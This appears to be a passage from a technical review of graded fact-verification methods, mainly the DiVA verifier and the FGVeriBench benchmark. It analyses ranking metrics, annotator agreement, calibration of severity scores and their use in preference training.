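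The gaps may still contain some information about severity. Suppose the judge labels answers correct, intermediate or incorrect. If each leads the next by at least 0.1, the correct answer must lead the incorrect one by at least 0.2. However, the sampling step never pairs answers that share a label, so if a near miss and a fabrication are both labelled incorrect, DiVA is not directly trained to tell them apart.

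The gaps between the published scores are hard to interpret. "Pluto" scores 0.0829 below "Dis Pater", although DiVA's own evidence describes them as names for the same god. "Venice", which is a city, scores 0.0969 below "Ponte di Rialto", which is a bridge. These gaps are nearly equal even though the flaws are very different, but two examples don't prove a general pattern.

Some other losses give more weight to the strength of a preference. The standard Bradley-Terry loss assumes that the probability of preferring one answer rises with the gap between the two answers' scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a model trained this way can learn the strength of preferences implicitly. For example, if judges choose the better answer in 60% of similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. If they choose it in 95% of pairs, the best gap is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. With DiVA's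 loss, the best gap is 0.1 in both cases.

Developers can also supply the strength of a preference explicitly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes how Meta did this for Llama 2, by adding a margin that depended on how strongly people preferred an answer. It also describes how researchers multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the strength of the preference for HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers. The paper criticises such numbers as arbitrary and recommends ordinal regression, a statistical method that learns the spacing between preference levels from the data. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead uses labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, and derives a different margin for each pair.

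DiVA could use severity in the same way. If the margin were 0.05 for a slight flaw and 0.3 for a serious error, the gap of 0.0829 between "Dis Pater" and "Pluto" would exceed the margin for a slight flaw. If annotators considered "Hades" a serious error compared with "Pluto", the gap of 0.2392 between them would leave a loss of 0.0608, and training would push the scores further apart. The gaps would then have a clearer meaning, but someone would first have to label how serious each error is, which Huang and colleagues designed their method to avoid.

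## How well verifiers rank answers to general and multi-hop questions

A graded score is useful only if better answers get higher scores than worse ones. To test this, Huang and colleagues built FGVeriBench, a benchmark of 1,679 questions, each with three answers of different quality. The verifier must rank the three answers from most to least factual.

### Building FGVeriBench

The questions come from six older datasets. There are 940 general questions: 203 from Natural Questions (NQ), 372 from TriviaQA and 365 from PopQA. The other 739 are multi-hop questions: 287 from HotpotQA, 298 from 2Wiki and 154 from MuSiQue. Huang and colleagues took five steps:

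1. They kept only questions with a single, unambiguous correct answer.
2. They had several language models answer each question.
3. A proprietary model labelled every answer correct, intermediate or incorrect.
4. For each question, they drew one answer with each label at random.
5. A language model and three graduate students checked the resulting order. The researchers discarded a question if at least two students thought its order was wrong.

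The students checked a model's proposed ranking instead of ranking the answers from scratch, which makes it easier to accept a doubtful ranking. Even so, they agreed with one another only 64.8% of the time. The fourth step also admits a question only if some model gave an intermediate answer to it, so the benchmark lacks questions that models get either plainly right or plainly wrong.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for the scoring models that developers use in training, has a similar factuality test with four answers per question. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked the labels. The researchers removed about 30% of the questions because the two models disagreed. Some of the wrong answers came from a model that had been told to make subtle mistakes. Scoring models detected these mistakes more easily than those that models make without being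 told to. FGVeriBench appears to use only answers written without such instructions, so its errors are probably harder to detect and more realistic.

### Scoring an order of three answers

Three answers form three pairs. Kendall's tau for one question is

τ = (C − D) / 3

where C is the number of pairs that the verifier puts in the right order and D is the number that it puts in the wrong order. Precision@1 depends only on which answer comes first. There are six possible orders:

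| Verifier's order | Pairs in the right order | Tau | Best answer first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, intermediate, incorrect | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Correct, incorrect, intermediate | 2 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Intermediate, correct, incorrect | 2 | 1/3 | No |
| Intermediate, incorrect, correct | 1 | −1/3 | No |
| Incorrect, correct, intermediate | 1 | −1/3 | No |
| Incorrect, intermediate, correct | 0 | −1 | No |

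A verifier that guesses has an average tau of 0 and a Precision@1 of 33.3%. Huang and colleagues average tau over the questions and multiply it by 100, so a tau of 80 means the verifier orders (1 + 0.80)/2 = 90% of pairs correctly.

A perfect binary verifier would always label the best answer correct and the other two incorrect, giving it a Precision@1 of 100%. It would correctly order both pairs that include the best answer but have to guess the order of the remaining two answers, so its average tau would be 2/3, or 66.7. A verifier with a higher tau must be better than chance at telling intermediate answers from incorrect ones, which a binary label cannot do.

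### What "intermediate" means in practice

Huang and colleagues describe the first rank as the most factual, the second as moderately factual and the third as containing severe errors. They publish two questions as data samples and two more to illustrate how verifiers work.

| Question | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| What nationality is Alice Delamar's father? | American | No information on Alice Delamar | French |
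| Who in *The King's Speech* played the man who was King of England in 1950? | Colin Firth | Colin Firth, with a confused explanation | George VI |
| What is the famous bridge in the city where the composer of *La costanza trionfante* was born? | Ponte di Rialto | Venice | Ponte Vecchio |
| Which Roman god of the underworld is also called Orcus or Pluto? | Dis Pater | Pluto | Hades |

None of the four second-place answers is a near miss, meaning a slightly false claim. The answer about Delamar is an abstention. The answer about *The King's Speech* gets the actor and the king right, but it objects that the question is about 1950 before adding that George VI was still king then, which suggests a conflict that does not exist. "Venice" stops one step short of the bridge, and "Pluto" repeats a name already in the question.

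The ranks are also inconsistent across questions. "Venice" and "George VI" each answer only the first part of their multi-hop questions, yet "Venice" ranks second and "George VI" ranks third, supposedly as a severe factual error.

These four examples show that tau on FGVeriBench measures more than how well a verifier grades severity, because the benchmark's ranking also reflects whether an answer is complete and clear. A verifier that correctly identifies Delamar's father as American but ranks a refusal last would get a tau of only 1/3 on that question. Four examples are too few to show how common each kind of intermediate answer is.

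### DiVA and its baselines

Huang and colleagues compared DiVA with simpler verifiers built on the same two small models. DiVA searches for evidence, compresses it and passes it to a trained scoring layer. The table gives the average tau, multiplied by 100.

| Verifier | General, Qwen2.5-7B | General, Qwen3-4B | Multi-hop, Qwen2.5-7B | Multi-hop, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, no search | 60.78 | 59.88 | 38.34 | 41.28 |
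| Generative with search, writes a ranking | 74.14 | 74.75 | 54.33 | 58.59 |
| Generative with search, writes scores from 1 to 10 | 73.91 | 75.11 | 54.58 | 63.68 |
| Trained scoring layer, no search | 60.41 | 54.12 | 43.34 | 39.71 |
| DiVA | 85.55 | 82.90 | 74.61 | 74.48 |
| DiVA without compression | 78.99 | 81.59 | 58.05 | 70.97 |

DiVA had the highest tau on all six datasets with both models. With Qwen2.5-7B, it ranked the best answer first (Precision@1) for 88.41% of general questions and 79.89% of multi-hop ones, compared with 79.95% and 65.68% for the generative verifier that searches and writes a ranking. DiVA had a lower Precision@1 than another method only on NQ, where it ranked the best answer first for 85.22% of the 203 questions and Qwen3-4B's written scores did so for 86.21%, a difference of two questions.

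When neither could search, the trained scoring layer was no better overall than the generative verifier. Adding search to the generative verifier raised tau by 13 to 17 points.

Three existing tools also did worse than DiVA. FActScore, run with GPT-4, had a tau of 67.39 on general questions and 62.25 on multi-hop ones. The larger version of MiniCheck had 64.61 and 50.48, and HHEM had 54.20 and 42.52. These results are weak evidence of how well the tools do their intended work. MiniCheck and HHEM compare a statement with a document, and a short answer such as "American" is not a statement until it is combined with the question. On multi-hop questions, FActScore still beat both search-based generative verifiers built on Qwen2.5-7B, so DiVA's lead over the strongest alternative is about 12 points rather than 20.

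### Telling intermediate answers from incorrect ones

The pair that matters most for severity is the intermediate answer and the incorrect one. Huang and colleagues don't report how often DiVA orders this pair correctly, but their averages set a minimum. On general questions with Qwen2.5-7B, a tau of 85.55 means that DiVA gets

3 × (1 − 0.8555)/2 = 0.217

pairs wrong per question. It fails to put the best answer first for 11.6% of questions, and each of those failures involves at least one wrong pair that includes the best answer. That leaves at most 0.217 − 0.116 = 0.101 wrong pairs per question for the intermediate and incorrect answers. DiVA therefore orders those two correctly for at least 90% of general questions. The same calculation gives at least 82% for multi-hop questions.

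This is the best evidence in the paper that DiVA can do more than separate right answers from wrong ones. But if many of the intermediate answers are refusals or incomplete, they may be easier to distinguish from a false claim than a small factual error would be.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The generative verifiers were not trained to rank answers. They were prompted to order them "from most to least factually correct", with no rule for refusals or incomplete answers. DiVA's scoring layer could learn such rules from its training pairs, which a model judge had ordered. A model judge helped order the answers in FGVeriBench in much the same way, so some of DiVA's lead may come from learning the judge's conventions rather than from judging facts better. Training a generative verifier on the same pairs would separate the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues did not try this.

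DiVA also worked from a compressed search record, while the generative verifiers read the full one. On multi-hop questions with Qwen2.5-7B, DiVA without compression scored 58.05, less than four points above the generative verifiers. Most of its 20-point lead there thus depends on compression. A generative verifier might also improve if it read a short summary of the evidence for each answer. The scoring layer looks more valuable with Qwen3-4B, where DiVA without compression still led by at least seven points.

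DiVA's training questions come from NQ and HotpotQA, which also supply two of the six test sets, but this overlap seems to matter little. With Qwen2.5-7B, DiVA's average lead over the verifier that searches and writes a ranking was 14 points on those two datasets and 17 on the other four. With Qwen3-4B, the lead was 12 points on both groups.

A few of the published baseline figures look like copying errors. The generative verifier that writes scores has the same TriviaQA and PopQA results with both base models, to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for separate runs. Its averages on general questions are therefore unreliable for at least one model. The smaller version of MiniCheck has a Precision@1 of 56.99% and a tau of 47.40 on both PopQA and HotpotQA. A Precision@1 of 56.99% is possible on PopQA, where it equals 208 of 365 questions, but not on HotpotQA, which has 287 questions.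 DiVA's results have no repeats of this kind.

### What compression, search and size contribute

Removing compression lowered DiVA's multi-hop tau by 17 points with Qwen2.5-7B but by less than four with Qwen3-4B. Huang and colleagues attribute the benefit of compression to cleaner evidence. Compression may also help by shortening the input. They trained the scoring layer on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens, and the record of several searches can easily exceed that. If the software cut off the excess, the layer may never have received the deciding fact.

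Compression made less difference in a related task. *STEC* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had a search model make eight attempts at each multi-hop question, grouped the attempts by answer, summarised the evidence for and against each answer, and had a verifier choose one. With Qwen2.5-7B, the summaries raised the share of exactly correct final answers, averaged over four datasets, from 33.9% to 34.7%. A three-billion-parameter model gained much more, rising from 20.7% to 27.8%. These gains are not directly comparable with DiVA's, since a verifier cannot choose the right answer if none of the eight attempts found it. They still suggest that the value of compression depends heavily on the model and on how it uses the evidence.

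The source of the evidence also mattered. The next table gives DiVA's tau over all of FGVeriBench with different search tools. The first row shows the result for the trained scoring layer without search.

| Evidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.87 | 46.92 |
| 2018 copy of Wikipedia | 74.32 | 70.77 |
| Google search | 79.46 | 77.05 |
| Both | 80.08 | 78.69 |

Even an old copy of Wikipedia raised tau by more than 22 points. Google raised it more, and using both scored less than two points higher than Google alone.

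When Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the scoring model but kept a seven-billion-parameter search model, DiVA's results hardly changed, and its smaller scorers still beat a generative search verifier with 14 billion parameters. Smaller search models, however, searched too poorly to give the scorer useful evidence. A developer with fixed resources should probably put them into the search model, although the researchers left combining a large search model with a small scorer to future work.

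### Binary labels

Huang and colleagues had people relabel answers from TriviaQA and HotpotQA as simply correct or incorrect, to test whether DiVA also works as an ordinary verifier. With Qwen2.5-7B, DiVA's accuracy was 88.58% on TriviaQA and 70.98% on HotpotQA. The generative search verifier reached 75.98% and 50.20%, and FActScore with GPT-4 reached 59.95% and 61.85%. DiVA's results with Qwen3-4B were similar, at 88.19% and 72.94%.

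DiVA's HotpotQA result is surprisingly low for a verifier that orders 89% of the pairs from that dataset correctly. The paper describes the test as checking whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones, but doesn't explain how it turns the scores into an accuracy. The result may be low because intermediate answers had to count as either right or wrong in this test. If the test applied one cut-off to every question, differences in DiVA's scores between questions could also have lowered its accuracy.

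### Long answers

For long answers, Huang and colleagues used three machine-written biographies of each person from FActScore. Humans had already checked the claims in these biographies, and the resulting scores gave the true order of the three.

| Verifier | Precision@1 | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4 | 60.62 | 45.00 |
| Generative with search, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.25 | 25.83 |
| DiVA, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.75 | 38.36 |
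| Generative with search, Qwen3-4B | 60.51 | 41.40 |
| DiVA, Qwen3-4B | 65.41 | 47.59 |

The paper's conclusion that DiVA outperforms FActScore on long texts holds only with Qwen3-4B. With Qwen2.5-7B, DiVA was slightly behind on Precision@1 and almost seven points behind on tau. Even with Qwen3-4B, its lead on Precision@1 was only 4.8 points, or about eight biographies if the test covered about 160 people, as the percentages suggest. Matching GPT-4 with a far smaller model is still a good result, though GPT-4 dates from 2023.

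With Qwen3-4B, DiVA's advantage over the generative search verifier also shrank, from 16 points of tau on multi-hop questions to 6 on biographies. Averaging over many claims may explain this, because a verifier can misjudge some claims in each text and still rank the texts correctly.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Huang and colleagues also had two Llama models write 16 answers per question and let each verifier choose one. They scored the chosen answer by token-level F1, which measures its word overlap with a reference answer.

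| Selector | Llama 3, NQ | Llama 3, MuSiQue | Llama 3, Bamboogle | Llama 3.1, NQ | Llama 3.1, MuSiQue | Llama 3.1, Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.82 | 11.14 | 15.02 | 19.22 | 9.81 | 13.72 |
| FActScore with GPT-4 | 25.81 | 10.44 | 19.05 | 19.72 | 11.36 | 13.42 |
| DiVA, Qwen2.5-7B | 24.38 | 14.60 | 23.40 | 22.23 | 11.78 | 17.58 |
| DiVA, Qwen3-4B | 26.14 | 14.28 | 21.39 | 22.15 | 11.61 | 19.01 |

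DiVA improved every result and beat FActScore in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gains range from half a point on NQ to eight points on Bamboogle, a set of 125 handwritten multi-hop questions.

Token-level F1 is a poor measure of truth, however. If the reference is "Colin Firth", the answer "Colin Firth" scores 1. "Colin Firth played George VI" is just as true, but only two of its five words match, so its F1 is 2 × 2/(5 + 2) = 0.57. A verifier that merely preferred short answers could raise the average F1 without making any answer more factual.

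The test also lacks two useful reference points, a majority vote, which picks the most common answer, and a perfect selector, which succeeds whenever any of the candidate answers is right. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) includes both when it compares methods for choosing among the same four answers. A majority vote would show whether DiVA's searches improve accuracy enough to justify running them, and a perfect selector would show how much room for improvement remained.

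A verifier that chooses among answers written from memory can do no better than the best of them. DiVA's search may already have found the correct answer by the time it scores the candidates, so it could write that answer instead of selecting one. Li and colleagues report that Search-R1, a search model built on Qwen2.5-7B, answered 42.4% of the Bamboogle questions exactly right. DiVA's best F1 on Bamboogle was 23.40, even though exact match is the stricter measure. The comparison is rough because Search-R1 was trained to search and writes short answers.

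### Newer models

DiVA's results come from two small models, and as of early December 2026 no one appears to have published FGVeriBench results for a 2026 model. DiVA's lead could be smaller with stronger models, because the generative search verifier improved steadily with size while DiVA gained little from a larger scorer.

The test in its current form does not work for some newer verifiers. EAVer, from Zheng and colleagues, labels claims only as supported or unsupported, so at least two of the three answers would tie.

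Errors in the benchmark's labels will matter more as verifiers improve. *DeepFact* (2026) tested a newer search-based verifier on three older factuality benchmarks, and experts re-examined the cases where its verdict differed from the label. Some differences came from ambiguous claims or from labels that did not match the evidence. A strong model could lose points on FGVeriBench for similar reasons, for example by giving the same score to both answers that name Colin Firth.

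## Whether severity scores are calibrated

A verifier can rank every set of answers in FGVeriBench correctly even if a score of 0.45 means nothing by itself. A developer who wants to hide every answer below a cut-off, or to report how severe a model's errors are on average, needs scores with a fixed meaning. That involves three separate demands:

- **Agreement:** different people give the same error about the same severity.
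- **Comparability:** a score stands for the same severity whatever the question.
- **Consequences:** errors graded as more severe do more harm when people rely on them.

Annotators can agree on severity scores that are poorly calibrated. If ten annotators follow a rule that wrong dates are always minor errors, they will all score a wrong date for when a patient should stop taking a drug as minor, even though that error could seriously harm the patient.

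### What 64.8% agreement means

Huang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the 64.8% agreement among the students who checked FGVeriBench's rankings, or how much agreement to expect by chance, so the figure is hard to interpret.

Each student in effect answered yes or no to a proposed ranking. Two students who each accept half of the rankings at random agree 50% of the time. If each accepts 80% at random, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. So if 64.8% is the average agreement between two students, it could be well above chance or slightly below it. If 64.8% is the share of rankings on which all three students agreed, the average pair agreed on 0.648 + 0.352/3 = 76.5%, because one pair in three still agrees when the students split two to one.

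The figure may also include questions that Huang and colleagues later discarded, in which case agreement on the final benchmark is higher. The figure measures only how much the students agreed on the order of the answers, and they might agree less if they had to grade each error.

### Correcting for chance with kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of model judges, gives the formula as

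κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater handed out labels at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If two raters each call a random 5% of errors severe, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of errors, but their kappa is 0. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern among model judges, which often agreed on one unbalanced category but had an average kappa of only 0.118 overall.

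For ordered levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for a near miss. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a clinician graded 20 facts as critical, supporting or peripheral without seeing the grades that a model had given them. The two grades matched for 14 facts and were one level apart for the other six. With half credit for those six, the observed agreement is (14 + 6 × 0.5)/20 = 0.85. The expected agreement was 0.595, so

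κ = (0.850 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595) = 0.63.

The sample had only 20 facts, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.32 to 0.86. The clinician lowered four of the model's seven "critical" grades to "supporting", so agreement was lowest on the most important grade.

Agreement can look strong or weak depending on the measure. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model judge and a panel of experts gave the same score on a five-level scale only 66.7% of the time, but 98.5% of their scores were within one level, and the weighted kappa was 0.84. A raw figure like FGVeriBench's 64.8% is therefore compatible with strong agreement or almost none.

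### Repeatability is not validity

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) studied words that speech-recognition systems invent when they transcribe company earnings calls. GPT-4o mini graded each invention five times as minor, moderate or severe, and the researchers kept the majority grade. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was above 0.79 across the five runs.

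GPT-4o mini usually repeats its own grades, but that doesn't show the grades are right. A judge that called every invented name minor and every invented number severe would have a perfect kappa with itself. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.87 on the same dataset, but they were marking which words the systems had invented, not grading their severity.

For every speech system, "moderate" was the least common grade, and Barański and colleagues conclude that inventions are mostly either harmless filler or serious distortions. But GPT-4o mini may tend not to assign the middle grade, and there was no human check to rule this out.

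A judge model can score consistently and still agree poorly with people. When Li and colleagues compared grading scales, Mistral-7B's scores for TruthfulQA answers were consistent across the three scales, with an intraclass correlation of 0.921. But across all six benchmarks, its agreement with people on the 0–5 scale was 0.596, the lowest of any model.

Model judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two model judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) warns for this reason against treating agreement among model judges as validity, although its own three judges agreed well, with kappas of 0.75 to 0.79.

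### How closely model judges match people

Some model judges agree with people as well as people agree with one another. In *CulturalRiddles*, two people scored answers from 0 to 3 with a weighted kappa of 0.80, and individual model judges agreed with them at 0.79 to 0.83. The two people gave different scores to 39% of the answers on which the judges disagreed about correctness, five times the rate for other answers. A developer could therefore use disagreement between judges to choose which answers to send to human reviewers.

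The results are weaker for the severity of factual errors. Wang had three people score 519 answers on the nine-level scale of *ERRORQUAKE*. The intraclass correlation was 0.66 for a single rater and 0.85 for the average of all three, which is higher because averaging removes some of the individual noise. For two model judges, it was 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average of both. This comparison favours the people because Wang picked the 519 answers to cover the whole range of severity, which tends to raise the correlation, while the judges' figures come from more than 60,000 answers.

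The judges were also too harsh. An expert reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored 2, meaning a moderate error, and considered 114 of them correct or only trivially imprecise. Some correct answers lost points for rounding a number differently from the reference, or for calling a ruler "emperor" instead of "king" when the ruler had used both titles. The published rates from a separate pilot with 100 answers imply that the judges scored 11 answers at 2.5 or above, while the human rater scored only two that high.

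Even so, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with those of each of the three people. The judges were therefore much better at ranking errors by severity than at assigning the right level.

A model's severity scores can also correlate well with human ratings overall but be biased for one kind of error. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, had 25 students rate image descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description contained one mistake about a person's age, gender, clothing colour or clothing type. When people and models compared the descriptions with a correct text, their ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.78. But people rated descriptions with colour mistakes about 16 points lower than those with age mistakes, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rated the two almost equally.

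Even human severity ratings can depend on how the experiment is set up. In a 2020 experiment, people rated colour mistakes as the worst and age mistakes as the mildest. When Sun and colleagues adapted that experiment, people rated gender mistakes as the worst and clothing-type mistakes as the mildest. The two experiments differed in how participants were recruited and what they were shown.

### How many levels raters can use

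Raters agree most at the ends of a scale. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), a model judge graded from 1 to 5 how far other models' answers had collapsed during a conversation. A human reviewer agreed with 98% of the 1s and 97% of the 5s but rejected 15 of the 19 grades of 4. The weighted kappa was still 0.97 because most grades were 1s or 5s. The judge reliably told mild cases from severe ones, but it seems to have used 4 as a default for unclear cases.

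Partial errors are hard to grade consistently even with only three labels. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compares a model's labels with a person's for 521 fields in machine-written citations. The two agreed on 80.4% of the fields, with a kappa of 0.67. The model gave a different label to 60 of the 312 fields that the person had labelled partial, including some where the citation had the identifier of a preprint instead of the published version. These disagreements matter because the partial label covers near misses, the errors for which a severity scale is most useful.

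Wang's scale has nine levels, but the human rater in the pilot reliably distinguished only six. Wang's ranking of models by the slope b changed greatly on coarser scales, so it depends partly on distinctions that the rater could not make reliably.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, people and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale. This doesn't establish the best number of levels, because raters could use fractions on every scale. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers, not how many levels a rater can tell apart. Together, the studies support scales of about four or five levels, provided that someone checks the middle levels against human grades.

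### Why training on rankings does not fix the level

Even if annotators agreed perfectly, DiVA's scores might not be comparable across questions, because its margin loss depends only on gaps between answers to the same question. Suppose every score for a question x shifts by a constant c(x):

f′(x, y, t) = f(x, y, t) + c(x)

where y is the answer and t is its compressed search record. The gap between the better answer and the worse one is then

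[f(x, y₊, t₊) + c(x)] − [f(x, y₋, t₋) + c(x)] = f(x, y₊, t₊) − f(x, y₋, t₋).

*Poolwise* (2026) argues that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to one question does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, because the constant cancels, or the ranking of those answers. Kendall's tau and Precision@1 therefore cannot detect the shift either.

For example, adding 0.3 to all the scores for the question about the Roman god would raise "Hades" from 0.2188 to 0.5188. This wrong answer would then outscore "Ponte di Rialto", the best answer to the question about Vivaldi, which scores 0.4448. DiVA's training loss and its results on FGVeriBench would not change.

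The real scores contain a milder case. "Pluto", the second-ranked answer to the question about the god, scores 0.4580, slightly more than the 0.4448 for "Ponte di Rialto", the best answer to the other question. No single cut-off could therefore accept the best answer to both questions and reject all the others. But one pair of examples is too little evidence to judge calibration, and "Pluto" may deserve its score because it is another name for the right god.

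DiVA's scores may still be roughly comparable across questions, because the model uses the same weights for every question and cannot set a separate constant for each one. If it learns to lower the score whenever the evidence contradicts the answer, it will probably do so for questions about both bridges and gods. However, the score may also depend on features of the question, such as its topic or length. These features shift the scores of all answers to that question equally, so the ranking loss does not directly penalize their effect.

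Huang and colleagues could test this by checking how often a correct answer to one question outscores an incorrect answer to another, but they do not report doing so. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which presents a model for scoring answers about images, acknowledges that its similar pairwise loss does not explicitly calibrate absolute scores.

Some uses of the scores do not require them to be comparable across questions. A developer choosing the best of 16 answers to a question needs only their order. If all the scores for a question are shifted by the same amount, the difference between two models' average scores on the same questions does not change, because the shift affects both models equally. But a shift can change the result if the developer counts answers below a cut-off or compares models tested on different questions.

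### Ways to give scores a common meaning

One remedy is to give raters anchor examples, sample errors with their correct grades. In early trials for *How2Everything* (2026), a benchmark of instructions for everyday tasks, many annotators flagged every difference from the reference as a critical failure, or missed obvious failures in fluent text. The researchers then added examples near the boundary between harmless and critical differences. In the final annotations, each annotator agreed with the majority verdict of the others 85% to 88% of the time.

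Anchors seem to have less effect on model judges. In *CulturalRiddles*, adding ten examples to the prompt changed the judges' kappa for correctness by only about 0.01. Wang's scale has three worked examples for each level, but the judges were still too harsh.

Another remedy is to train the verifier on human severity ratings instead of rankings. With a squared-error loss, if people and the verifier both rate an answer 0.8, the loss is 0. Adding 0.3 to the verifier's score raises the loss to 0.3² = 0.09, so training discourages the shift. *Poolwise* points out that this pulls the scores towards the raters' own levels. If annotators were stricter about medical questions than about history, the verifier would learn to score medical questions more strictly too.

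Squared error treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. Ordinal regression avoids this assumption by learning cut-offs between the levels and using the same cut-offs for all questions. Suppose the levels are serious error, near miss and correct, and the cut-offs are −1 and 1. With a standard logistic curve, a score of 0.5 gives these probabilities:

- serious error: 1/(1 + e^1.5) = 0.18;
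- near miss: 1/(1 + e^−0.5) − 0.18 = 0.44;
- correct: 1 − 0.18 − 0.44 = 0.38.

If all scores for this question rose by 1, the probability of a near miss would fall to 0.30. If people had labelled the answer a near miss, the loss would increase and training would push the score back down.

A developer can also leave the verifier as it is and convert its scores afterwards, using human grades for answers that played no part in training. Suppose people grade 400 such answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated):

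| Verifier's score | Answers | Average human severity | Converted severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 100 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 100 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Above 0.50 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Severity should fall as the verifier's score rises, but the two middle groups are in the wrong order. The developer merges them and uses their average severity, 1.5, for both. A new answer with a score of 0.45 then has an estimated severity of 1.5.

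This conversion is right on average but can be wrong for particular types of question. If the 200 answers in the middle groups were half general and half multi-hop, the two types could have average severities of 0.9 and 2.1, and both would still convert to 1.5. A single conversion that preserves order also cannot fix the DiVA example, because it would always rate "Pluto" as no worse than "Ponte di Rialto". Separate conversions for general and multi-hop questions would help, but they need more human grades and cannot correct differences within each type of question.

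### Why a severity grade is not a risk estimate

These methods make a verifier's scores match human grades, but they don't show how much harm an error will do. A grade describes only the error, while the risk also depends on who reads it and whether they act on it. Suppose a model writes 500 mg instead of 50 mg. If a pharmacist would miss the mistake 1% of the time and a patient at home would miss it 50% of the time, the risk is 50 times higher for the patient, though the grade is the same.

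To estimate risk, researchers would have to compare grades with what happened to people who used the answers. Wang instead converts severity scores into expected "catastrophic" errors per million queries, which range from about 3,000 for Llama 4 Maverick to 63,000 for Gemma 3 4B. These numbers are poor estimates of real-world risk because they come from the model judges that graded too harshly, and because the benchmark includes trick questions meant to provoke fabrication. Wang also counts any score of 3 or more as "catastrophic", which includes naming the wrong person in connection with a historical event.

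### Probabilities used as severity levels

Prompt writers can also confuse severity with the probability of an error. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom et al., 2025) describes an entry in a competition to find false or unsupported words in models' answers. Systems had to give each passage a probability of being a hallucination, and the organisers compared these with probabilities from human annotations. The target was therefore how likely people were to mark a passage, not how severe the error was.

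One of the team's prompts nevertheless told the model to choose the probability by the type of error:

| Probability | Type of error in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | Severe factual errors or contradictions |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Unverifiable or speculative content |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Minor inconsistencies or unverifiable details |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Minor inaccuracies or vague ambiguities |

If an answer dates a treaty to 1921 and the evidence gives 1920, the date is certainly wrong, so the probability of an error should be close to 1. But under the prompt's instructions, the score should be 0.1 to 0.3 because the error is small. An unverifiable claim that may well be true gets at least 0.5 if the model puts it in the second band.

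The system then marks a passage as a hallucination only if its probability is above 0.5. So it would normally leave the wrong date unmarked, however strong the evidence against it, but could mark the claim that may be true. The entry still ranked highly in the competition, perhaps because people also mark serious errors more consistently than small ones. If the model were prompted to give probability and severity as separate numbers, the system could mark the date as a minor error.

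## How severity is used in preference optimisation

Preference optimisation needs only the order of the two answers in each pair, so a severity score can help even if it is poorly calibrated across questions. It can rank answers that binary labels score the same, which provides more training pairs, and it can make the training loss depend on how bad the rejected answer is.

### How many pairs a verifier can order

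Suppose a developer samples eight answers to a question, giving 28 pairs. If only one answer is correct, binary labels order the 7 pairs that contain it and leave the other 21 tied. If no answer is correct, all 28 pairs are tied, so the hardest questions provide no training data. In general, *k* correct answers among *n* give *k*(*n* − *k*) ordered pairs, which is at most 16 when *n* is eight.

A verifier that also separates near misses from fabrications can order many more:

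| Eight sampled answers | Pairs ordered by binary labels | Pairs ordered by three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 3 near misses, 4 fabrications | 7 | 19 |
| 4 near misses, 4 fabrications | 0 | 16 |

In the first row, each near miss is the preferred answer in four pairs and the rejected answer in only one. Training on all 19 pairs would therefore push the model towards these false answers on balance, whereas training on the 7 binary pairs would push it away from them. To avoid pushing the model towards false answers, a developer can keep only pairs in which the preferred answer is correct and use severity to decide how much each pair should count.

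The fraction of supported claims is usually enough to rank one long answer above another. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people, scored them with FActScore, and preferred the higher-scoring biography in every pair. Excluding ties, this gives at most 45 pairs per person, or 13,320 in total. The seven-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs made 58% fewer errors per claim in biographies than Llama-2-chat. But an answer with a single claim can only score 0 or 1, so this method does not help with short answers.

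Pairs with tied scores also cause problems if the developer keeps them in the training data. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that many pairs of image descriptions had indistinguishable hallucination scores. The researchers filtered these pairs out because choosing a winner at random would have added noise.

### Why ordinary DPO ignores severity

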